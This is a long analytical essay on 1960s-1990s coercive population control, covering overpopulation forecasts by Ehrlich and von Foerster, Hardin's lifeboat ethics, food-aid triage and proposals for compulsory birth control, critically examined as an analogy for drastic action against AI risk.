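# Coercive Population Control and What It Suggests About Drastic Action on AI

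## Overpopulation forecasts and what coercion means

Coercive population control is the use of force or threats by a government to change how many children people have. Governments practised it most widely between the 1960s and the 1990s, when many scientists, aid officials and politicians expected population growth to cause famine. India's government sterilized millions of people between 1975 and 1977, many of them against their will, and China's government began limiting most urban couples to one child around 1980. Officials in both countries argued that gentler methods would work too slowly to avert the danger. Some people now make a similar argument about artificial intelligence. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, to cause human extinction, and they propose bans, surveillance or military force to stop it.

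### Why populations grew after 1945

Death rates in Asia, Africa and Latin America fell steeply after the Second World War, while birth rates stayed high. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, became the textbook case. Its death rate was 22 per thousand people in 1945. The insecticide DDT, introduced in 1946, brought malarial mosquitoes under control. The death rate fell by 34% between 1946 and 1947 and was down to ten per thousand by 1954. *The Population Bomb* (1968), by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, gives these figures and credits malaria control with most of the drop. Worldwide, life expectancy rose from about 46 years in 1950 to about 74 today, according to Statistics Times' *Demographics of World*, a compilation of United Nations figures.

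Population growth depends on the gap between births and deaths, so a country can have a lower birth rate than another and still grow faster. In 1966, by Ehrlich's figures, Costa Rica had 41 births per thousand people and Haiti had about 46. But Costa Rica had fewer than nine deaths per thousand, while Haiti had more than 20. Costa Rica was therefore growing at over 3% a year and Haiti at roughly 2.5% or less.

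Writers of the period liked to express such rates as a doubling time. A population that grows at a constant rate r follows N(t) = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is its starting size. Setting N(t) equal to 2N₀ and taking logarithms gives

doubling time = ln 2 / r

Since ln 2 is about 0.693, a population growing at 2.1% a year doubles in 0.693 / 0.021, or about 33 years. People tend to overestimate this time because they overlook compounding. A town of 1,000 people that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years, compared with 50 years if it gained a flat 20 people a year.

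The other measure that matters is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at a given year's birth rates. Replacement fertility is the rate at which a population eventually stops growing. Where mortality is low, it is about 2.1, slightly more than the two children needed to replace the parents, because some girls die before they can have children and slightly more boys than girls are born. A population can keep growing for decades after fertility falls to this rate. In 1968 about 40% of people in poor countries were under 15, so the number of parents was going to rise for a generation even if every couple stopped at two children.

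World population growth peaked at 2.3% a year in 1963, according to Our World in Data, a rate that doubles the population in 30 years. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) uses the UN's latest full estimates, the 2024 revision, and gives a growth rate of 0.83% for 2026, a doubling time of about 84 years. The total fertility rate fell from about 5.3 in 1963 to about 2.2. But the number of people added each year has hardly changed. Ehrlich put it at some 70 million in 1966, and Our World in Data gives 69 million now, on a population more than twice as large.

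Forecasters don't expect the world's population to double again. Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) reports that the UN's central projection has the population peaking at just under 10.3 billion in 2084. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%. A decade earlier the UN had put it at around 30%, which shows how far even careful population forecasts can shift in ten years.

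### Two forecasts

In November 1960, the journal *Science* published *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ. The curve reached infinity at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years, and the paper's title gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026.

Exponential growth never reaches infinity on any date, because its rate stays fixed. Von Foerster and his co-authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, let the rate rise with the size of the population. Their reason was that people communicate and cooperate, as fruit flies in a milk bottle do not, so a larger population might be better at feeding itself and holding off natural hazards. With the growth rate almost proportional to N, the fitted solution is

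N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population roughly doubles each time half the remaining years go by. The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that this meant doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. For the start of 2025 the formula gives about 96 billion people. The UN figure for that year is 8.23 billion.

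It is hard to say how seriously von Foerster meant the forecast. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the choice of day, which was von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, given the paper's own margin of error. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and describes it as tongue-in-cheek, with two serious purposes. It was meant to show how little anyone can learn from a fixed model about a system that adapts, and to urge people to act on population growth before physical limits stopped it. Von Foerster and colleagues thought food technology would keep pace, so our descendants would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". The paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population constant, which they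 said meant cutting the birth rate by about half. The methods they listed were legislation, heavy taxes on families with more than two children and the loss of tax deductions, but not contraception.

The curve matched two thousand years of population estimates. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its projections were also fairly accurate for the next three decades, through the 1980s, and began to fail only around 1993. Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster left out the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children. That is surely a large part of it, but the decline in fertility includes years when the governments of the two most populous countries used force, and the world total doesn't separate voluntary declines from coerced ones.

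Ehrlich's forecast was nearer in time and entirely serious. He was a butterfly specialist, little known outside his field, when *The Population Bomb* appeared in May 1968. The book went on to sell millions of copies, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and wrote that the next nine years would "probably tell the story". He cited bad harvests in 1965 and 1966 that had wiped out a decade of gains in poor countries, a 2% fall in food per person worldwide in 1966, and the shipment of a quarter of the US wheat crop to India. He also presented Raymond Ewell as an expert on India's food supply and quoted him as saying he could not see how the country would feed another 200 million people by 1980.

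Famines struck Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia, among other places, in the 1970s, but they killed millions of people at most, nowhere near Ehrlich's number. High-yielding wheat and rice, the main part of the Green Revolution, raised harvests faster than populations grew. An opinion piece on the website of the Genetic Literacy Project (2026), drawing on Our World in Data, puts deaths in major famines at 29.7 million in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s. This comparison somewhat overstates the progress, since most of the 1960s deaths came from the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward, which government policy caused.

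Ehrlich mentioned the new wheat and rice varieties in the book, as a hopeful sign whose potential nobody could yet evaluate. If that was true, he should have forecast a wide range of outcomes, but he wrote that there "will be famines". Population Connection, an American advocacy group that he helped to found, is therefore too generous in calling the rise in crop yields unforeseeable.

### From information to force

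Ehrlich defined population control as the conscious regulation of human numbers to meet the needs of society as a whole, not only those of individual families. Family planning starts from the number of children a couple wants. Both can involve the same clinics, but they conflict when the couple wants four children and the planner wants them to have two. A government can then respond with anything from persuasion to surgery under guard.

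| Measure | What the government does | What refusing costs |
|---|---|---|
| Information and free services | Explains contraception and supplies it without charge | Nothing |
| Incentive | Offers a payment or benefit for accepting birth control | The payment or benefit |
| Disincentive | Penalizes refusal or withdraws a benefit | A fine, or something like a ration, a job or a school place |
| Target | Tells officials how many sterilizations or other procedures to deliver | Nothing on paper; in practice, whatever pressure the official can apply |
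| Physical force | Sends police or health workers to carry out the procedure | Refusal is impossible |

In 1960, much of the world lacked even what the first row describes. MacEachern (2026, *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*) found a letter in von Foerster's papers from a woman in Nova Scotia who had read about the doomsday article while facing an unwanted pregnancy in middle age. She wrote that overpopulation would soon take care of itself if women could have only the children they wished for, but that they had "no real choice". Von Foerster replied that he agreed with everything she wrote. Selling contraceptives was then a crime in Canada. A state can also override people's decisions by forcing births on them, and in 1960 nobody could say voluntary methods had failed in places where the law forbade them.

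Coercion means getting compliance by force, or by threatening to take away something people need or are entitled to. Hardly anyone disputes that holding a man down for a vasectomy is coercive. Many of the disputes over less clear cases depend on the baseline used for comparison. The philosopher Robert Nozick, in his essay *Coercion* (1969), separated threats from offers by asking whether the proposal would leave a person worse off than in the normal and expected course of events. "Expected" can mean what usually happens or what morality requires, and these can give different answers. Suppose a government stops selling cheap grain to families with a third child. An official who regards the grain as a gift will say the state has stopped giving it, while a family that has always had the grain and cannot eat without it will call the rule a threat. Under the definition above, the family is right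 because it needs the grain.

Payments are harder to classify. One view is that an offer cannot be coercive, however poor the person who accepts it, because it adds an option and takes none away. But someone whose children are hungry may have no acceptable way to turn down a month's wages, and a government that could relieve the hunger without conditions has chosen to bargain over an irreversible operation while the family is hungry. This is probably more accurately called exploitation than coercion. The label matters less if the family was entitled to relief anyway, because the "incentive" is then a threat to withhold what the state already owes.

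Targets raise a different problem, because they put pressure on officials without changing patients' legal rights. A health worker who will lose pay for missing a monthly quota has a reason to mislead, harass or threaten patients, whatever the written policy says about consent. People can therefore disagree about whether a programme was voluntary, depending on whether they judge it by its rules or by what happened in the villages.

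### The emergency argument

The case for moving down the table towards force usually had the same structure. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. **The forecast.** A catastrophe is coming unless something changes.
2. **The deadline.** There is little time left in which to prevent it.
3. **The failure of voluntary measures.** Persuasion and free services will not be enough.
4. **The effectiveness of the drastic measure.** Compulsion, or whatever the proposal is, would prevent the catastrophe.

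The conclusion is that the drastic measure is justified. All four premises appear in Ehrlich's two-page prologue, though he stated the third conditionally. He wanted to try incentives and penalties first, and to use compulsion "if voluntary methods fail".

Each premise needs its own evidence, and support for one is easily mistaken for support for the rest. Doubling times are relevant to the forecast, but they don't show whether free contraception or compulsory sterilization would lower births. Ehrlich's deadline even weakened the case for his remedy. If famine was certain within the decade, birth control could do little to prevent it, because most of the people who would need food in 1975 were already alive. He accepted that the famines would come regardless, and said that population control would prevent worse later. But then the nine-year deadline was no reason to skip slower methods.

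The argument is also incomplete even if all four premises are true. None of them covers the harm to the people subjected to the measure, or what happens if the forecast turns out to be wrong after the operations have taken place. Anyone who draws the conclusion has made a judgement about that harm, often without stating it.

Political scientists have a theory of why such arguments persuade. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), called the process securitization. A speaker declares that something people value faces a threat to its existence, and therefore claims the right to set aside ordinary rules. Ehrlich's warning that mankind would "breed itself into oblivion" closely fits this description. The theory explains how invoking survival moves a question out of normal politics, where opponents can demand evidence and courts can intervene.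 It leaves open whether the danger is real, so it cannot refute a forecast.

Buzan and his co-authors added that the declaration achieves nothing until an audience accepts it. The United States, where Ehrlich's book sold so well, never enacted a compulsory limit on births. India used force on a national scale while its government had suspended civil liberties, and China did so under one-party rule. In those countries, the audience that had to accept the emergency was largely officials and planners, and the villagers on whom surgeons operated had very little say.

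## Proposals to withhold food aid from hungry countries

In *Famine 1975!* (1967), William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a diplomat, argued that the United States should choose which hungry countries to feed and let others starve. They expected famines across the poor world by the mid-1970s, too soon for birth control to prevent them, and thought American surpluses would be too small to relieve them all.

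### Triage among nations

The Paddocks took their method from triage, which military doctors use to save the most lives when a field hospital has more casualties than they can treat. The doctors set aside the soldiers who will die even with treatment, and also those who will live without it, however much pain they are in. They treat the soldiers whose survival depends on prompt care.

The Paddocks thought Libya and the Gambia would manage without aid. They wanted to feed Pakistan and Tunisia, which had made some effort at population control and seemed well enough governed to benefit. They considered Egypt, Haiti and India beyond help. India had about 500 million people at the time. The Paddocks judged a country hopeless if its population growth had passed what its farms could produce and "inadequate leadership and other divisive factors" made disaster inevitable (quoted in Partridge, 1980,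 *On the Survival of People and Nations*).

Ehrlich endorsed the scheme in *The Population Bomb*. He saw "no rational choice" except some form of it, and thought the Paddocks' book might come to be seen as one of the most important of the age. His version sorted regions as well as countries, so one part of India might get food from rich nations while another got none. Migration controls would keep people in the unaided areas from moving to the aided ones.

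The philosopher Partridge thought the comparison with a hospital failed. A wounded soldier either lives or dies, but in a country some people eat well while others starve, and no famine kills everybody, so it is unclear what it would mean for India not to "survive". Governments also change. The Paddocks had praised the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos as Asia's freest democracy and treated Egypt's leader as a determined enemy of the United States. By 1980, Marcos had ruled under martial law for eight years and Egypt was an American ally. Donors can review their decisions every year, so they don't have to make an irrevocable choice as a battlefield doctor does.

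Triage also makes sense only if the supplies saved go to patients who can use them, and American grain withheld from India could easily have gone to South Vietnam instead. The Christian magazine Sojourners reported that of nearly $1 billion in food aid projected for fiscal 1975, between $250 million and $300 million would go to Cambodia and South Vietnam for political reasons. India and Bangladesh would each get less than $100 million even under the most generous option.

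### Hardin's lifeboat

The ecologist Garrett Hardin, already known for "The Tragedy of the Commons", his essay on the overuse of shared resources, made a more ambitious argument in two 1974 articles. *Lifeboat Ethics* (Hardin, 1974) appeared in *Psychology Today*, and the longer *Living on a Lifeboat* (Hardin, 1974) appeared in the journal *BioScience*.

Hardin pictured each rich country as a lifeboat. The American boat carries 50 people and has room for 60, and 100 swimmers are asking to come aboard. If the passengers take everyone, the boat will sink. If they take ten, they must choose which ten, and they use up the spare capacity that would carry a country through a crop disease or a bad season. Hardin would therefore admit nobody. He granted that this was unjust, and said that passengers who felt guilty were free to give up their seats.

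He then added unequal growth. The United States had 210 million people in 1973 and was growing by 0.8% a year. Hardin imagined an equal number of people outside the boat, roughly the combined populations of Colombia, Ecuador, Venezuela, Morocco, Pakistan, Thailand and the Philippines, growing by 3.3%. After 87 years, the time the American population would take to double, the totals would be

United States: 210 million × 1.008⁸⁷ ≈ 420 million

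The seven countries: 210 million × 1.033⁸⁷ ≈ 3,540 million

An American who shared equally with one other person in 1973 would have to share with more than eight in 2060.

Hardin's argument about famine concerns a proposed world food bank, to which countries would contribute what they could and from which they would draw what they needed. He expected governments that could always draw on it to stop storing grain in good years. He also thought it would remove a natural check on population. Without outside help, he argued, a population that has outgrown its land shrinks after a crop failure. Imported food prevents this, so growth resumes from a higher level and the next failure endangers more people. He compared aid to the pawl of a ratchet, the catch that lets a wheel turn only one way. Eventually, he thought, donors would be unable to keep up, and the whole enlarged population would face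 famine.

If this last step is right, even someone who cares only about saving lives has a reason to withhold food. Suppose food aid saves a million people in a country whose population is growing at 2.5% a year. The population would double in 28 years, and a famine that then killed the same fraction of it would kill two million.

Hardin's case is stronger without the lifeboat metaphor. No population can grow at 2% or 3% a year indefinitely, and governments have less reason to prepare for a bad harvest if they bear none of the cost. Hardin also pointed out that American farmers, grain merchants, railways and shipping lines profited from the $7.9 billion that the Food for Peace programme spent between 1960 and 1970, so their enthusiasm was poor evidence that the food helped its recipients. Overfarming also erodes soil. According to the University of Texas' *Summary of “Carrying Capacity as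 an Ethical Concept” by Garrett Hardin*, he thought aid pushed people past the limits of their land sooner, which may leave the land able to feed fewer people than before.

News reports also supported Hardin. Time reported famine in Ethiopia and the Sahel, and said one poor harvest could bring mass hunger to India. In a draft paper, *Fear of Trying* (Berg, 1975), the World Bank's Alan Berg attacked triage and lifeboat ethics but accepted that warning signals about food and population had been appearing for at least a decade. It was reasonable in 1974 to fear that things would get much worse. But Hardin's argument needed two further claims, that growth would continue until it ended in collapse and that letting people starve now would prevent the collapse.

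### Food supply and access to food

A country's capacity, unlike a boat's, can change with its seeds, fertilizer, irrigation and trade. In March 1975, The Press' *‘Leave poorest to starve’ argued* (1975) quoted a critic, Dr Barraclough, who observed that France had about as much arable land per person as India and still exported food. In *From Malthus to Sustainable Growth* (Keyfitz, 1991), the demographer Nathan Keyfitz made the point more cautiously, writing that an innovation can suddenly widen one limit while another, nearer limit appears. So Hardin was right that limits exist, but he couldn't infer where they were from the yields of 1974. He doubted that new crop varieties would raise food production much, and added that whether they did hardly mattered, because people also need forests, clean beaches and solitude. Those needs are reasons to want a smaller population, but they are very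 weak reasons to let anyone starve.

The lifeboat metaphor also leaves out how food reaches people. In *Poverty and Famines* (Sen, 1981), the economist Amartya Sen examined the Bengal famine of 1943, which he estimated killed about three million people. Bengal's food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime spending had driven up the price of rice, and farm labourers' wages had not kept pace. Sen called what they had lost "entitlement", meaning the ability to get food by growing it, buying it, working for it or receiving it from the state. He found a similar pattern in Bangladesh in 1974. Floods destroyed rural jobs and prices soared, even though there was more food per person than in the years just before and after.

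Some critics think the official figures hid a larger crop failure in Bengal, and supply matters when there is too little grain to buy at any price. But Sen's account points to a remedy that Hardin ignored. Drought in 1972 and 1973 cut the grain harvest of Maharashtra, in western India, to roughly half its usual size. The state government hired people to build roads and dig reservoirs, employing nearly five million at the peak. Their wages let them buy grain brought in from elsewhere, and the state avoided mass starvation.

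### Whether famine would limit population

Famine is also a bad way to hold a population down. The Bengal famine killed about 5% of the province's people. A population growing at 2.5% a year replaces a loss of that size in

ln(1 / 0.95) / 0.025 ≈ 2 years

or somewhat longer, because births also fall during a famine. To stop growth in this way, a country would need such a famine every two or three years. Hardin described the cycle himself: without aid, the population falls, grows back and falls again. His comparison of deaths is therefore incomplete. He counted the large famine at the end of the ratchet but should have set against it all the famines that would happen without aid.

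His argument also depends on people continuing to have as many children when fewer of them die. But in most poor countries after 1945, births fell too, years or decades after child deaths did. The order was less regular in Europe, where French couples began having fewer children while child mortality was still high, and English fertility fell before infant mortality did.

Fewer child deaths do not automatically slow population growth. If a quarter of children die, a couple who want four surviving children need 5.3 births on average, and if one in twenty dies, they need 4.2. Either way, they raise four children. Growth slows when parents stop having extra children as insurance or decide they want a smaller family. Schooling, paid work for women and access to contraception all affect that decision. Sen's later work on the Indian state of Kerala concerns a fall in births of this kind. In The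 New York Review of Books in 1994, he objected that talk of a population "bomb" encourages people to treat parents as a source of harm to be disciplined, rather than as people who can reason about a shared problem.

Hardin had already answered the demographic version of this argument. He wrote that two decades of foreign aid had produced no clear case of development lowering population growth, and that world growth of over 2% a year showed "no signs of slackening". This was hard to dispute at the time because births fall later than deaths, but the growth rate had already peaked in 1963. Hardin also expected growth to slow faster in the United States than in poor countries. Thailand, one of the seven poor countries he discussed, has now stopped growing, while the United States has not. His growth rates imply about 1.1 billion people in the seven countries by 2024, but the UN's estimates total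 about 575 million.

Bangladesh is a harder test, because supporters of triage later called it hopeless. In the early 1970s, more than 200 of every thousand children there died before age five, compared with about 30 now. The total fertility rate has fallen from nearly seven births per woman to just over two. Hardin was right that saving lives would lead to many more people, but while the population has grown to about two and a half times its 1974 size, the rice harvest has more than tripled.

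### Singer's duty to aid and its conditions

The philosopher Peter Singer had argued for nearly the opposite of Hardin's conclusion in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972), written while refugees from East Bengal were starving. He wrote that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. A passer-by, for example, should wade into a pond to save a drowning child even if it muddies their clothes. Singer argued that neither the distance of the refugees nor the number of other people who could help makes a moral difference, so giving is a duty for people in rich countries, not optional charity. He took seriously the objection that population growth would make relief merely postpone starvation. If so, he thought, the right response was to pay for population control, and people who believed this had as strong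 a duty to give as anyone else.

Singer answered triage more fully in the second edition of *Practical Ethics* (1993). He thought a policy that prevented more deaths later would deserve consideration even if it was morally disgusting, but he objected to exchanging a certain evil for an uncertain one. Cutting off aid would kill tens of millions of people now to avert a famine that might come in fifty years, when the population might be three times as large. If starvation now was sure to prevent a famine that would kill three times as many people, withholding aid would save lives on balance only if that famine was more than one-third likely. Singer thought voluntary measures offered a fair chance of avoiding both starvation now and famine later. Women in poor countries had six children on average in 1965 and just under four by 1991, while the use of contraception rose from 8% to more than half.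 These figures are weaker evidence that voluntary measures work than they appear, because they include China, whose government had used force.

Singer nevertheless came to defend conditions on aid. In a later postscript to his 1972 article, he wrote that there was a serious case for refusing aid to a country that took no steps to slow its population growth, and for using aid to press governments to take "strong measures". He denied that this was coercion, arguing that rich countries had no duty to give aid that would not reduce hunger in the long run and that nobody forced a government to accept it.

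That defence works best for development money, which a donor can reasonably send where it does most good. It works badly for food, because a threat to stop shipments is coercive when families depend on them. Singer's own principle also makes rescue a duty, so withholding food is more than declining to offer a gift. *Practical Ethics* concedes that the policy could be very harsh on poor citizens who have no say in what their government does. It also matters what the donor demands. Pressure on a government to stop restricting contraceptives, which is the book's example, would give people more choice, while pressure for "strong measures" could leave them with less.

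### The forecasts and India's harvests

The Indian government's Economic Survey allows a fairly direct check on the forecasts. In the table, the harvest shown for each year was gathered mainly in the year before, and a minus sign means India exported more grain than it imported.

| Year | Harvest (million tonnes) | Net imports (million tonnes) | Grain available per person per day (grams) |
|---|---|---|---|
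| 1966 | 72 | 10.3 | 408 |
| 1971 | 108 | 2.0 | 469 |
| 1975 | 100 | 7.5 | 405 |
| 1978 | 126 | −0.6 | 468 |

Ehrlich had quoted the forecaster Louis Bean, who gave two-to-one odds that harvests would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years. The prediction held for one year. The next two harvests were over 99 million and 108 million tonnes. Ehrlich also mocked an Indian diplomat, Madan Kaul, for hoping that India could feed itself by 1971, and wrote that nobody he had met who knew the situation expected self-sufficiency by then, "if ever". Kaul was too optimistic by several years. India exported slightly more grain than it imported in 1972, but drought and higher oil and fertilizer prices set it back, and it did not do so again until 1978.

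The last column gives the optimists less support. Grain per person in 1975 was no higher than in the crisis year of 1966, and by the late 1970s it had only returned to about the level of 1971. A country can stop importing grain because its poor cannot afford more. In *Famine Prevention in India* (1988), Jean Drèze warned against overstating India's success, since relief in a crisis did little more than keep people "barely alive".

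Hardin expected India's population of 600 million to double in 28 years, and asked whether later generations would thank the countries whose aid had made this possible. The 2001 census counted 1.03 billion people. India passed 1.2 billion about a decade later, when its death rate was roughly half that of the early 1970s.

The United States never followed the Paddocks' list, although President Johnson did hold back wheat shipments to press India to change its policies. The pressure may have pushed the Indian government to invest more in farming, which would give some support to Hardin's view that dependable aid makes governments careless. But abandoning India would have gone much further than using shipments as pressure, since the country's net food imports in 1966 were enough to give nearly 70 million people the average ration for a year. Indian farmers were just beginning to plant the new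 wheat on a large scale when *Famine 1975!* appeared, and within four years they had more than doubled the wheat harvest.

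## Scientists' arguments for compulsory birth control

The Paddocks gave up on India partly because they thought birth control would come too late. Their book appeared in 1967. That November, Kingsley Davis, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science* that the usual kind of birth control programme would fail however early it started. Davis wanted population growth to stop. More than 30 governments were trying or planning to slow it, nearly all by supplying contraceptives to couples who asked for them.

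### Davis's case against family planning

A programme that helps couples have the number of children they want can prevent only the births they don't want. Its greatest possible effect is therefore

births women have − births women want

In *Population Policy*, Davis applied this to Taiwan, which family planners regarded as their best success. Taiwanese women who married and lived through their childbearing years were having about 6.5 children each, and surveys suggested they wanted about 4.5. Even if every one of them used a perfect contraceptive, the population would still grow by nearly 3% a year and double in about 23 years. Surveys in Tunisia, Java and two parts of India found that people wanted an average of 4.0 to 4.3 children.

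Davis also doubted that the Taiwanese campaign had caused much of the fall in births there. The number of births per thousand women of childbearing age had already dropped from 211 in 1951 to 170 in 1963, the year the campaign began. The decline then sped up, but by the end of 1966 only about 9% of these women had been fitted with an intrauterine device through the campaign. He attributed most of the decline to factory jobs, city life and cramped housing.

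Davis reasoned correctly about the limits of contraception, a question many family planners had avoided. But the number of children people want can also fall. Davis expected it to, and he used American women as a guide to how far. They considered 3.4 children ideal, and at that family size Taiwan's population would have doubled every 41 years. Taiwan's total fertility rate instead fell below replacement in the mid-1980s and is now below one, though the government never made birth control compulsory. Davis's own figures showed that couples had been cutting their births for 12 years before the family planning campaign started. This is evidence against the family planners' claims of success, and at least as strong evidence against the idea that only governments could bring births down.

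Davis's remedies ranged from equal pay and education for women to an end to tax breaks for parents, a tax on children, payments for sterilization, and "a requirement that illegitimate pregnancies be aborted". He wrote that governments need not resort to direct compulsion, but requiring abortions would seem to be direct compulsion. He also described what a government would do if it copied the conditions in which births had fallen before: squeeze consumers, keep housing scarce, force mothers to work outside the home and make haphazard political arrests. He called this a "catalogue of horrors" and offered it as a reason to find attractive alternatives to family life.

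### Hardin's commons

A year later, *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) gave a more general defence of compulsion. Hardin imagined herdsmen who share a pasture. Each one keeps all the profit from an extra animal, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought parents were in the same position. He thought appeals to conscience would not help, because people who ignored them would have more children and eventually outnumber those who listened. He concluded that society needed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and he rejected the United Nations' position that families should decide their own size.

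Economists would describe this as a problem of costs shifted to others. Let b be what another child is worth to its parents, c what the parents pay to raise it, and e the net cost to everyone else. The parents will have the child if

b > c

but people as a whole gain only if

b > c + e

Suppose c is 80 and e is 30. A couple who value a third child at 100 will have it, for a total loss of 10. A couple who value one at 150 will also have it, for a total gain of 40. A charge of 30 per child would deter the first couple but not the second, whereas a two-child limit would stop both. So even where costs fall on others, the argument favours a charge over a ban, provided that parents can afford the charge.

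The argument also requires that parents pass on a large part of the cost of raising their children. Hardin acknowledged that if each family depended only on its own resources, and the children of improvident parents starved, the public would have no interest in how many children people had. He blamed the welfare state for shifting the cost to the public. But India and most other poor countries had barely any welfare state in 1968, and village families fed their children from their own land and wages. Their children did add to crowding in schools and overuse of forests and grazing land, but the argument was still weakest in the places where governments would soon use the most force.

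Also, e is not always positive. Children grow up to pay taxes, invent things and support the old, which is why many governments with low birth rates now pay people to have children. And when a shared resource is being ruined, its users can usually protect it directly. Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel prize in economics largely for work such as *Governing the Commons* (1990), which described fishing grounds, pastures and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations under their own rules. They limited the catch or the number of cattle, without needing to limit how many children people had.

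Hardin used "coercion" very loosely. His examples included laws against bank robbery, taxes and parking meters, and he never said what the equivalent for births should be. Accepting parking meters does not imply accepting compulsory surgery. He did require the agreement of a majority of the people affected, but a majority who want two children can restrict a minority who want five without giving up anything themselves, so the coercion would not be very mutual.

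### Licences and sterilants

The economist Kenneth Boulding had already proposed a market in permits to have children in *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century* (1964). The government would give every girl, as she reached maturity, certificates for about 2.2 children, or whatever number would keep the population constant. Ten units, each called a "deci-child", would entitle a woman to one legal birth. A woman with 22 units could have two children and sell the remaining two units, or buy eight more to have a third child. Boulding thought the scheme would even out incomes, since the rich would spend money on children and the poor would earn money by not having them.

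Boulding's scheme is clever, and it avoids the main defect of a uniform limit because people who care most about having a large family can have one. But what people will pay also depends on their wealth. A destitute woman might sell all 22 units at 18 to feed her parents and regret it at 30. The scheme also doesn't settle the hardest case, which is what to do when a woman without a certificate is pregnant. The state could fine her, though she may have no money, or it could force her to have an abortion or take the child away. If it did none of these, nobody would need to buy a certificate.

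Melvin Ketchel, a physiologist at Tufts University, wanted to avoid policing individuals. In *Fertility Control Agents as a Possible Solution to the World Population Problem* (1968), he proposed that governments give whole populations a substance that made conception less likely, through the water supply in cities and by other means elsewhere. No such substance existed, but he thought researchers could have one ready for field trials in 5 to 15 years. Officials would adjust the dose to cut the birth rate by 5% to 75%.

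The effects of Ketchel's plan would differ greatly from couple to couple, though it looks fair because everyone gets the same dose. Suppose the dose cut each woman's monthly chance of conceiving by three-quarters. The table shows the chance of at least one conception in five years of trying.

| Monthly chance without the agent | Conceives within five years, without it | Conceives within five years, with it |
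|---|---|---|
| 20% | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 2% | 70% | 26% |

Very fertile couples would mostly wait longer to conceive, while many who already had difficulty would have no children. Officials would then have to decide who deserved an antidote, which would mean policing individuals, as Ketchel had hoped to avoid.

Ehrlich discussed a similar idea in *The Population Bomb*, in which the government would ration the antidote. He said the option was unavailable because of the "criminal inadequacy" of biomedical research, and that society would probably fall apart before any government tried it. Even so, he wanted a new federal Department of Population and Environment to fund work that might lead to mass sterilizing agents.

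### Berelson's comparison

In 1969 Bernard Berelson compared 29 proposals for slowing population growth in *Beyond Family Planning*, which was also published in *Science*. He was president of the Population Council, an American organization that supported family planning abroad. The proposals ranged from better maternity care and television campaigns to pensions for parents with few children. The involuntary ones included Boulding's licences, Ketchel's agent, Davis's required abortions, and the physicist William Shockley's scheme to give all women long-acting contraceptives that could be removed only with official permission.

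Berelson grouped the proposals into eight types and judged each type on six criteria. He put existing family planning programmes through the same test. Four of his sets of ratings, slightly shortened, were these:

| Criterion | Involuntary control | Incentives | Social and economic change | Family planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific readiness | Low | High | High | Generally high |
| Political viability | Low | Moderately low | Generally high | Moderate to high |
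| Administrative feasibility | Low | Low | Low | Moderate to high |
| Affordability | High | Low to moderate | Generally low | High |
| Ethical acceptability | Low | Low to high | Generally high | Generally high |
| Presumed effectiveness | High | Uncertain | High in the long run | Moderately high |

He concluded that family planning compared well with the proposed replacements. He thought the compulsory measures would be cheap and effective if a government could carry them out, but he doubted that governments could, or that people would or should accept them. The "high" rating for effectiveness is probably too generous, because a country without enough clinics to offer contraceptives to villagers who want them could not enforce birth licences on unwilling ones.

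Berelson was not neutral, since he was defending his own organization's work. Davis had quoted an enthusiastic Population Council report as an example of what was wrong with the field. Still, Berelson's method was better than those in most of the work he reviewed. Davis, Hardin and Ehrlich had each compared existing family planning programs with hypothetical compulsory ones, while Berelson asked the same questions about both.

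Berelson might also have asked who would bear the burden. In March 1969 Frederick Jaffe, vice-president of Planned Parenthood, sent him a table of proposed measures for reducing American births. Jaffe (1969), in *Memorandum to Bernard Berelson*, separated measures that would affect everyone from those whose impact would depend on income and social position. A tax on children belongs in the second group, since a rich couple can pay it and keep having children.

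### Ehrlich on India

Ehrlich's plans for the United States relied mostly on financial incentives. He would have added $600 to a family's taxable income for each of the first two children and $1,200 for each one after that, so a couple earning $25,000 with ten children would pay tax on $35,800. Poor families would keep enough for food, clothing and shelter. He also suggested taxes on cribs and nappies, lotteries open only to the childless, and prizes for men who had a vasectomy before having a third child. By 1971 he had gone further, urging governments in his book *How to Be a Survivor* to make it a crime to have more than two children, according to EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published*.

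Ehrlich supported compulsion in India from the start. Sripati Chandrasekhar, who became India's health minister in 1967, had suggested sterilizing every man with three or more children. Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have pressed the Indian government to go ahead, and should have sent helicopters, vehicles, surgical instruments and doctors to train people to perform vasectomies. He wrote, "Coercion? Perhaps, but coercion in a good cause". Critics often quote the phrase on its own, but the surrounding passage doesn't soften it. In the next paragraph he compared population growth to a cancer and said the operation to remove it would require "many apparently brutal and heartless decisions".

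The scale would have been extraordinary. The British biologist Alan Parkes had put the number of eligible men at about 40 million. With 1,000 surgeons each performing 20 operations a day, five days a week, the work would take

40,000,000 / (1,000 × 20 × 5 × 52) ≈ 7.7 years

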